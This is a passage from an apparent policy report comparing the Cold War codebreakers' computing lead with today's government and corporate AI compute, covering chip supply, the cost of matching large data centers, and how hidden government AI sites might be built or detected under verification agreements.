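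| Special-purpose machines | Demon and Goldberg in 1977; many others by 2013 | Same dates | Partly, by 2013 | Partly, by 2013 |
| Crays | When the maker announced each model | Cray-1 in 1982; others later | Mostly still secret | Maker's published speeds |

### The agency tells its own story

Snyder wrote in 1977 that it was time to acknowledge the codebreakers' contributions to the computer industry "for the first time". The official acknowledgment was new, but David Kahn had already told the public in *The Codebreakers* (1967) that the agency relied heavily on computers.

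An earlier draft survives in the CIA's files. NSA's *Letter to (Sanitized)* (1977) enclosed it that July, after a briefing on declassification. In the draft, Snyder wrote that it was time to acknowledge that "NSA, too, uses computers". The package also contained a memo from Donald Rumsfeld, the former defense secretary, about protecting codebreaking secrets for more than thirty years. The agency was therefore preparing to publicize its computers while planning to keep other secrets much longer. The CIA filed the package as secret and released it in 2003.

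Snyder left software out of both versions but gave different reasons. In the draft, he wrote that its influence on the industry was hard to demonstrate. In the published article, he cited a lack of space. Either could be true, but software also contained a general-purpose computer's codebreaking methods. The draft also included lists of Atlas's and Abner's instructions, but the agency's reprint of the article omits them.

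According to Burke, the agency declassified Snyder's study of general-purpose computers partly because it wanted good publicity. The study first appeared in the agency's internal journal, and computing journals published versions of it in 1979 and 1980. The agency's choice of what to release affects any estimate of its lead, because for decades the public heard most about the computers that had helped industry and least about the special-purpose machines, where the agency's advantage in speed was probably greatest.

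### What the Soviets could have known

In the summer of 1960, two NSA mathematicians, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, defected to the Soviet Union. According to *Betrayers of the Trust*, an internal account that the agency released in 2004, they became friends while doing codebreaking work at a US naval base in Japan, joined NSA in July 1957 and moved to its Office of Research and Development in January 1958.

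They were at the agency when it signed the Harvest contract and while Lightning's contractors were looking for faster circuits, so they may have known about both projects. That September, they appeared before reporters in Moscow. Time's *Traitors' Day in Moscow* reported that they told what they "knew or suspected" about secret US intelligence activities.

It is harder to find out what they told the Soviets in private. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who copied many of its files, wrote a history of the service with Christopher Andrew. East Carolina University quotes their history as saying that the KGB was "disappointed" with the quality of the two men's information. That judgment covers everything the men supplied, so we can't tell from it whether they discussed computers.

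Herwitz and Pomerene had presented Harvest's design about seven weeks before Martin and Mitchell left, so the Soviets did not need a defector to learn about it. The two men could have added that the customer was NSA and perhaps described the problems the machine was meant for, but no source here shows that they did.

Even the published speed would have been useful to a Soviet cipher designer. Suppose that testing one key means processing 200 characters:

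- keys tested: 4,000,000 ÷ 200 = 20,000 a second, or about 630 billion a year
- possible 50-bit keys: 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion
- time to try them all: nearly 1,800 years

Since seven more bits would cancel even a hundredfold speedup, a cautious designer could defend against an unknown machine without ever finding it.

Longer keys would not have fixed a badly designed cipher, so the Soviets would have gained much more from learning which of their ciphers the agency could break, and how. Consistent with this, the agency tolerated publications about its computers' designs but kept its methods and targets secret.

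### Methods without machines

For 24 years, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept secret a discovery that did not depend on any special machine. Before the discovery, people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key first. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. A receiver could publish one key for enciphering messages and keep a different key for reading them. This is now called public-key cryptography.

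Ellis could not find a practical way to do it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one. Small numbers are enough to show the idea:

1. The receiver chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 5, and publishes their product, 15.
2. To send the number 7, the sender raises it to the 15th power, divides by 15 and keeps the remainder, 13.
3. The receiver uses the two primes to work out a secret power, 3. Raising 13 to the third power gives 2,197, and dividing that by 15 leaves 7.

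In practice, the primes are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical for an outsider to recover them from their product. Developing the method required no contractor, parts or factory. Cocks has said he worked it out in his head one evening at home, where he was not allowed to write it down.

GCHQ kept its work secret for much longer than its lead lasted. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. The next year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a method very similar to Cocks's, about three and a half years after GCHQ had it. GCHQ revealed in December 1997 that it had been first, but by then the method was public knowledge.

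IBM and NSA kept a longer lead in differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by enciphering pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them. The method works because adding a key to two numbers leaves their difference unchanged. For example, 7 and 4 differ by 3, and adding a key of 5 turns them into 12 and 9, which still differ by 3. Later steps in the cipher change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others, and the more likely ones give information about the key.

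Don Coppersmith, who helped design the DES cipher at IBM, said in 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it. After discussions with NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret, because explaining them would have revealed a powerful method for attacking other ciphers and reduced the US advantage in cryptography.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, about 16 years after IBM had found it. Their best attack on the full DES needed about 141 trillion chosen blocks of text, so its designers had protected it well. Other designers had not known about the technique. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and differential cryptanalysis can break its original version with only eight chosen blocks.

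The tables that made DES resistant were public from the start, so outsiders could see the result of the secret knowledge without understanding it. They spent years asking why IBM had chosen those tables, and some suspected that NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

These two cases don't show how long a method usually stays secret. The public knows about them because outside researchers rediscovered the methods and insiders later confirmed the dates. A method that nobody outside has rediscovered may still be secret.

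### Why the computers came out sooner

Contractors could clearly keep secrets, since IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis for nearly two decades. They also kept the agency's special-purpose machines out of public view. ERA built both Atlas and Demon, but only Atlas had commercial versions, because nobody outside codebreaking needed a Demon.

The agency could also keep a project secret but lose control of its techniques when engineers changed jobs. Shortly before the agency cancelled Nomad in 1954, several of Raytheon's leading engineers left to found the Computer Control Corporation. According to Snyder, the company sold circuit cards based partly on their work for Nomad. Snyder also saw the influence of Bogart, the agency's editing computer, in Control Data's 1604 and 160.

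Keeping a computer's design secret also mattered less than keeping a codebreaking method secret. A foreign government that read about Harvest would still have had to find a company able to build it and spend millions of dollars, whereas a cipher designer who read about differential cryptanalysis could have started strengthening a cipher at once. The agency could therefore let IBM publish much of Harvest's design without giving up its lead, but publishing the attack would have ended the lead in methods almost immediately.

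Even large numbers of machines could stay secret if nobody else wanted to buy them. The Navy had more than a hundred Bombes in Washington during the war, and Britain built ten Colossus machines. The Bombes' role against Enigma and the existence of Colossus did not become widely known until the 1970s. Burke notes that neither NSA nor its British counterpart was the first to disclose the wartime success against Enigma. They had kept it secret for about thirty years, though thousands of people had worked on it.

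## Do the conditions behind the Cold War lead exist for AI computing?

Four conditions helped the codebreakers get ahead of the computer market in the 1950s: the government was the dominant buyer of the most advanced computers, suppliers needed its money, a leading machine cost only a few million dollars, and some of what the codebreakers needed was not for sale. By the 1970s, other customers mattered more to the suppliers.

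In AI computing, governments owned the largest known machines until about 2023. Companies have since overtaken them by a wide margin.

### Who owns the AI computers?

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a list of about 500 large AI computers that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They searched the web in 12-day windows for phrases such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on TOP500 and on a database of well-known AI models. Each computer had to use AI chips, occupy a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine at the time.

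Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or funding.

The largest known machine changed hands over the same period:

| Date | Largest known AI supercomputer | Owner | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government laboratory | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
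| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese supercomputing center | 108,000 | – | – |
| June 2023 | Frontier | US government laboratory | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

The early government machines are weak evidence of a government lead in AI. Scientists used them mainly for research in many fields, and few people were training large AI models in 2019. Once those models began to make money, companies expanded much faster. The performance of their leading machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public-sector machines.

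The list covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it probably understates the companies' share, because governments usually publish more about their computers than companies do. Laboratories like the one that runs Frontier do publish more, but a web search would miss a classified machine.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, relies less on what owners disclose. It estimates how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, then attributes them to owners. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owners of the other 29% included smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese companies and national laboratories.

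If a government secretly bought ordinary Nvidia chips, they would still count toward Nvidia's sales, so Epoch's total should include them, though perhaps under the wrong owner. Unless Epoch has attributed many government chips to the five large companies, the world's governments together own well under 29% of the chips in that total. But Epoch does not track every manufacturer, and it would miss chips that an agency designed for itself.

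A government could also use much more compute than it owns by renting chips, which Epoch credits to the cloud companies that own them.

### Companies outspend the intelligence agencies

In spring 2026, after their first-quarter results, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to $725 billion that year (Business Standard, *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*). In July, Amazon raised its plan to $220 billion and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion (NDTV Profit, *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*). After the third quarter, the four companies were on course to spend as much as $740 billion (Financial Times figures in Finance.ua, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*). Most of the money goes to chips and data centers.

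The US government publishes the totals of its two intelligence budgets. The National Intelligence Program, which pays for the NSA, the CIA and other agencies, received $78.1 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, received $30.9 billion the same year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*.

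The combined intelligence budget is $109 billion, and the four companies plan to spend almost seven times as much. Amazon alone plans to spend twice the intelligence budget. That budget also has to cover salaries, satellites and everything else the agencies do, so the gap in spending on computers must be much wider.

The gap between cloud companies' investment and intelligence budgets may widen further in 2027. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to invest up to $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The two intelligence programs have requested $132 billion.

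### What would it cost to match the largest data center?

Colossus 2, in Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX, which took over xAI. In September 2026 it was the largest known AI data center, and its computing equipment could draw about 946 megawatts. By November a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, had overtaken it in power, at 1,037 megawatts. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

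Colossus 2 still had the most computing capacity in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July, meaning the same peak speed as about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

The largest openly known government machines are much smaller than Colossus 2. Frontier needs 40 megawatts, about 4% as much power as the equipment at Colossus 2. In March 2025 the leading public machine was El Capitan, at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Its performance was equal to about 44,000 H100s, which is 22% of the first Colossus and 4% of Colossus 2. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced that it plans to build a machine called Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

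The cost of New Carlisle gives a price for copying Colossus 2. Epoch put it at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts in May, according to Tech Jack Solutions:

- cost per gigawatt: $35 billion ÷ 1.1 = $31.8 billion
- cost of 946 megawatts: 0.946 × $31.8 billion = $30.1 billion
- share of one year's intelligence budget: $30.1 billion ÷ $109 billion = 28%

Estimates based on other sites are higher. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost an estimated $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At that cost per megawatt, a copy of Colossus 2 would cost $35.6 billion.

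The first Colossus had $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts, which is about $23.3 billion of hardware a gigawatt. Pilz and colleagues estimate that buildings add about $10 billion a gigawatt, for a total of $33.3 billion. Their power figure for the first Colossus includes cooling and other overheads, but Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 does not. If overheads add 40%, as Epoch usually assumes for operators outside the largest cloud companies, the copy of Colossus 2 would need 1.32 gigawatts and cost about $44 billion, or 40% of the intelligence budget.

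A government could spread the $30.1 billion over five years, which comes to about $6 billion a year, or 5.5% of the current intelligence budget. Electricity to run the copy at full power would add about $800 million a year at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. The agencies would have to give up other work or get more money, but they could probably afford one such site.

Harvest, at its 1959 contract price of $11.4 million, was far easier to afford. The published intelligence budgets do not go back that far. According to Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, for example, the disclosed military totals start in 2007. Measuring Harvest against today's budget gives a rough comparison:

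| | Cost | Share of the 2026 intelligence budget |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, adjusted for inflation | About $130 million | 0.12% |
| Harvest, at the same share of the US economy as in 1959 | About $680 million | 0.6% |
| Copy of Colossus 2 | $30 billion to $44 billion | 28% to 40% |

Even by the more generous measure, a copy of Colossus 2 would weigh on the budget at least 44 times as heavily as Harvest.

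Matching the industry's total capacity would be much harder than matching one site. Epoch estimates that AI computers draw tens of gigawatts worldwide. At New Carlisle's price, every ten gigawatts would cost $318 billion, or almost three years of the whole intelligence budget.

But a government would not need the world's largest data center to train a leading model. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, according to Pilz and colleagues. If that ratio still holds, a site with a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity could handle such a run. It would use about 95 megawatts and cost about $3 billion, less than 3% of the intelligence budget. These figures exclude the experiments developers run before the final training run, which may need a lot of additional compute.

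### Suppliers with plenty of customers

IBM needed a government customer for its supercomputer in 1955, but Nvidia does not depend on any one government. According to Epoch AI, about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 came from projects that governments outside the United States supported or helped to arrange, and companies seem to own most of the resulting computers.

That could change if private money ran short. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, according to Finance.ua. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. LaC News24 reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

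If investors became less willing to pay for this expansion, data center companies might look for government contracts, as IBM did. In August, there was little sign that investors were about to pull back. In a study for Epoch of Anthropic's expansion, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more AI compute.

Governments also have fewer needs that the AI market doesn't serve. An intelligence agency can translate intercepted messages or search for weaknesses in software with the same kinds of models that companies develop for their customers. The chips used to train these models are already specialized, so an agency has much less to gain from designing its own than the codebreakers gained from their comparators.

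The market serves some other government work less well. Simulations of physical processes usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI models can use 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits. As manufacturers devote more of their chips to low-precision arithmetic, weapons laboratories may have to pay extra for the precision they need. Buying those chips would not give a government a lead in AI.

### Why a few factories make the chips

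The most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, most of them owned by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for companies including Nvidia, AMD and Google. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

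Money alone would not quickly create another TSMC, because a new factory also has to learn how to avoid defects. A chip like the H100 covers about eight square centimeters, which is unusually large, and a single flaw can ruin it. In a simple model, the fraction of chips without a flaw is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

*A* is the chip's area in square centimeters and *D* is the average number of flaws per square centimeter. Suppose that an experienced factory has 0.1 flaws per square centimeter and a new one has 0.5:

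- experienced factory: e^(−0.8) = 45% of chips are perfect
- new factory: e^(−4) = 1.8% are perfect

One silicon wafer holds about 60 chips of this size, so the experienced factory would get 27 perfect chips from it and the new factory would get one. Real losses are smaller, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. But a factory reduces its flaws mainly by processing many wafers and tracing the causes of the flaws, so the companies with the most customers learn fastest.

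A state without such a factory has to buy the same chips as everyone else, and other governments can stop the sale. France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have all invested in AI computing at home. Pilz and colleagues point out that the United States could cut off their chip supply if their projects threatened its lead.

The United States is in a stronger position because Nvidia, AMD and Google are American companies, but it still relies heavily on factories in Taiwan. The narrow supply chain could also help inspectors, which is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

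### China

China's government has more influence over its chip and AI companies than the US government usually has over American ones. It has also tried to plan computing capacity for the whole country. Its "East Data, West Computing" project aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) in 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

We can infer little about AI from that target because it refers to 32-bit arithmetic. It would equal 4.5 million H100s if we counted only the chips' ordinary circuits, but 300,000 if we counted their much faster matrix circuits, which use 16-bit numbers.

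Individual sites give a better idea of what China can build. Huawei's Horinger data center has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Matching Colossus 2 would take nearly 14 Horingers, which together would cost about $87 billion and need 2,300 megawatts. Horinger cost two to three times as much per unit of compute as a copy of Colossus 2 would, depending on which estimate of the copy's cost is right.

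China's main problem is chip supply. Export controls prevent its factories from buying EUV machines, and China cannot yet make its own. In 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. By 2028 that figure could fall to about 1% if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which gives it a 99-fold advantage in total compute. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only about 11% as much compute. Huawei plans to make up for its less advanced factories by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip to use this method will not arrive until 2030.

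The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei even further behind. It argues that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output, which implies a starting point below 0.5% of that output. The article argues for keeping US export controls, so it may emphasize their effects, but even Epoch's higher figure leaves Huawei far behind Nvidia.

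A change in US export policy could increase China's AI compute faster than Huawei could. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million would equal 37 Horingers or almost three copies of Colossus 2.

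Outsiders know less about China's computers than about America's. Chinese owners stopped reporting machines to TOP500 in 2022, presumably to avoid attention and US sanctions. Estimates of "Chinese" compute also combine the holdings of private and state-owned companies without showing how much the government could use. If the government ordered the companies to pool their chips, it could assemble far more compute than it owns directly, though the export controls would still limit the total.

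### What a determined government could do

The intelligence budget may understate what a state can afford. Governments can tax, borrow and give orders, and in an emergency they spend on a scale that no company can match. In 1945 the United States spent about $83 billion on defense, more than a third of its economic output. That is about $1.5 trillion in today's money, twice what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. The difference is even larger as a share of the economy, since US investment in data centers and their equipment was 1.4% of output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

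Even the peacetime defense budget is larger than the companies' plans. A Senate committee approved $852.5 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. A $30.1 billion copy of Colossus 2 would take 3.5% of that. Most of the budget is already committed to pay, weapons and maintenance, but a president and Congress who thought AI was decisive could find the money.

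There is a precedent for spending that much in secret. The project to build the first atomic bomb cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or about $35 billion today. It took less than 1% of US wartime defense spending, and a copy of Colossus 2 would take a similar share if the government spread the cost over four years. The public learned about the project only when the first bomb fell on Japan, although Soviet spies had known about it for years.

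Intelligence spending can also rise quickly. The 2027 budget request for the Military Intelligence Program was $50 billion, $19.1 billion more than the program received in 2026. An increase of that size would pay for more than half of a copy of Colossus 2. The Defense Department publishes only the total request, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money, if any, would go to AI computers.

A government could also take control of computers that companies have already built. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so Washington would need to give orders to only a few executives. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* argues that nationalization has already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, government contracts and control over who gets compute. Washington has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving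 the government 5% of the company.

This is a very broad definition of nationalization. Owning 5% of OpenAI would not let the government decide what the company does with the computers it uses, most of which it rents. Seizing data centers would give a government real control but no new capacity, and competitors, customers and foreign governments would already know about the sites.

Even a government with unlimited money would need time to build new capacity. Companies have built the largest AI data centers in under two years, but since 2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. If that continued and a government took 18 months to copy Colossus 2, the record would be six times as high by the time the copy was ready. Epoch's projections for individual sites imply somewhat slower growth. In them, Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents at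 the start of 2028, a little over three times the capacity of Colossus 2.

The government would also need more than a million advanced chips from factories that already can't meet demand. Under the Defense Production Act, a US president can make American companies fill government orders first. That would put the government at the front of Nvidia's queue, but Nvidia's other customers would probably notice when their deliveries were late.

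## By what routes could a government hold hidden AI computing power, and would it be found?

A government that wanted less computing power than Colossus 2 has would delay fewer orders from Nvidia's other customers. It could put chips in a secret building, divert them from other owners, use the classified part of a commercial cloud, or take over companies' existing data centers. A foreign government would have to search for a secret building, but it could find a commercial data center on a map and still not know what the computers inside were doing.

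### Building a secret site

A site with 100,000 H100 chips would have about 9% of Colossus 2's capacity, close to the tenth that may be enough to train a leading model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the power use of that many chips at about 130 megawatts. According to *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, a standard Nvidia server holds eight H100s and can draw 10.2 kilowatts:

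- servers: 100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500
- power: 12,500 × 10.2 = 127,500 kilowatts, or about 130 megawatts

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a figure closer to 150 megawatts, which includes the switches that connect the servers.

Even 130 megawatts would supply about 120,000 American homes, and almost all of it turns into heat that the site has to remove. The government would also have to disguise the delivery of 12,500 servers and keep technicians close by. Teague and colleagues point to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

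If such a site stayed secret, outsiders would not know its owner, use or size. The purpose of the Navy's Bombes similarly stayed secret for about thirty years, but the Navy did not have to hide them from satellites.

### Diverting chips

To equip a secret site without appearing in Nvidia's sales records, a government has to get chips indirectly. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how a state might do this under an agreement that requires monitoring hardware on AI chips. It could move monitored chips out of a declared data center and tamper with them, stockpile chips that lack the hardware, or manufacture new ones in secret. Secret manufacture is the least likely for now because few factories can make advanced chips.

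A government could also get chips from smugglers. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. 140,000 chips would be more than enough for a 130-megawatt site, but they probably went to many buyers, and a government would have to gather them in one place or connect them over a network.

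Diversion hides who owns the chips and how many they have. The speed of an H100 is public, as the speed of a Cray-1 was, but two early Cray-1s still have no publicly known owner.

### Classified cloud regions

A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a company runs for government customers, with government clearance to hold secret material. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and kept it "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks. Amazon announced a far larger expansion on November 24, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025).

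Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction starting in 2026. That is as much power as ten of the 130-megawatt sites would use. The cost is about $38 billion per gigawatt, which is within the range of estimates for a copy of Colossus 2. The plan therefore probably involves large numbers of AI chips.

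Amazon did not say how it would divide the new capacity among its Top Secret regions, its Secret regions and GovCloud, which serves agencies with sensitive but unclassified data. The share available for classified work could therefore be small or nearly all of the 1.3 gigawatts. Amazon listed some general uses, such as cybersecurity, drug discovery and the analysis of satellite images, but did not say how much computing each agency would get. The figures are also planned maximums, so Amazon could build less.

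The arrangement most resembles Harvest, whose design was public but whose purpose was secret, although Amazon has been more open about its customers than IBM was. A rival can add the announced capacity to its estimate of American computing power but cannot tell whether an agency is using the chips to translate intercepted messages or train a new model.

### Taking over private data centers

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 would give a president some access to private data centers, but not ownership of them. The government could use the act's priority power to make Nvidia fill its orders first. That power also covers services, so Washington could probably require a cloud company to run a government job before its other customers' jobs. A company generally has to accept a government order for something it normally sells. If filling the order delays other customers' work, the act protects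 the company from their claims for damages.

The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. AI chips might well qualify in an emergency.

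The Defense Production Act does not let the president seize a data center. The original law allowed the government to requisition property in return for compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman had taken over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authorization from Congress. A president who wanted to run data centers directly would therefore need the companies' consent or another legal basis, most likely a new law. Most of the act also expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

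The priority power does not make an order secret. To keep one secret, the government would need classified contracts and staff with security clearances, and customers would notice if a large share of a cloud company's capacity became unavailable. A modest order would be easier to hide. Satellites and electricity records would reveal very little, because the data center would be in the same place and use about the same amount of power.

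Only the use would be secret, much as it was when the agency rented time on SEAC in 1950. Anyone in the field could have known about that computer without knowing what it was calculating for the codebreakers.

### Searching for buildings

Large data centers are easiest to recognize by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s would use about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. The site would probably need a row of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers would look odd on a building that size, because only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have one, versus 43% of larger ones.

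Smaller sites look more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s would fit into a shipping container. Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every one above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and they think intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

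A 130-megawatt site is well above that limit, but a government could try to disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult but cannot rule out hidden sites of that size. They are very uncertain about what deliberate concealment could achieve.

Infrared satellites can help identify data centers because computers that run around the clock keep a building at a nearly constant temperature. But neither infrared nor ordinary images can reliably distinguish AI chips from other computers. *Compute at Scale* estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centers above 100 megawatts in 2023, and companies have built many more since. Some cryptocurrency mines are just as large. US officials have identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, including sites of up to 500 megawatts. A government might therefore leave the building in plain sight and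 lie about what was inside.

Electricity records have the same weakness, since smelters and chemical plants also draw a steady load day and night. A site could also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A navy could in principle power 100,000 H100s with similar equipment, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.

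### Under the sea or underground

Teague and colleagues examined whether a government could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They estimated the chips would need 75 to 100 pods of about two megawatts each, spread over two to nine hectares. No one has independently confirmed an underwater pod that powerful. A pod Microsoft tested off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kilowatts.

Seawater would cool the pods well, and existing types of undersea cable could carry the power. Repairs would be much harder than on land, where technicians regularly unplug, clean and replace the parts that connect AI chips. In current underwater designs, nobody can reach a failed part until a ship has raised the pod, so the operator would have to install many spare chips and connections or accept long delays.

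Once the pods were running at a depth of about 35 meters, currents would usually spread the heat too thinly for satellites to detect. Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers' hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But a country's territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from shore, so a foreign navy would probably have to enter them to listen. Ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

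The construction work would be easier to spot. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Most broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can look for ships that have stopped doing so. Few shipyards can build large pressure-resistant hulls, and those are well known. But if a government finished the work before an agreement took effect, inspectors might have to wait for a repair ship to appear.

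Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich and determined state could build such a site but would probably choose a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building instead. This judgment is reasonable given the engineering problems they describe, although their heat and sound calculations are order-of-magnitude estimates. They did not study in the same detail how often inspectors would find the easier alternatives. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart caution that these may not show whether a tunnel contains a data center.

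### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory partly because buildings are easy to disguise. They think a search for secret data centers might still work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

Koopmanschap and Barten used data from Epoch AI to see how well existing records account for chips:

| Frontier AI chips worldwide | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 million |
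| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million |
| In China, without a particular company | 1.1 million |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.4 million |

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch had located only about 15% of the total, or some three million chips, though it was looking just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million untraced. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

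The true limit could be higher, because a government might control chips recorded under a cloud company's name. But a million is probably far more than any one government has hidden, since small companies and universities must have bought many of the untraced chips for ordinary reasons.

New chips would be easier to track. If inspectors followed every new chip from the first day of an agreement, they would only have to search for chips hidden before then. A government that expects an agreement and intends to break it therefore has a reason to start hiding chips early.

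A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so if somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think current chips are probably not secure enough to stop a capable state from extracting the key, and that better ones would take at least two years to develop. Chips in an air-gapped region might not be able to answer at all.

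Suppliers of other equipment keep records too. An order for transformers or industrial chillers could point to a site even if the chips were smuggled, and a project costing billions of dollars is likely to leave a trail of payments. These clues are weaker when the government owns the suppliers or can hide the spending in a classified budget.

### Inspectors and informants

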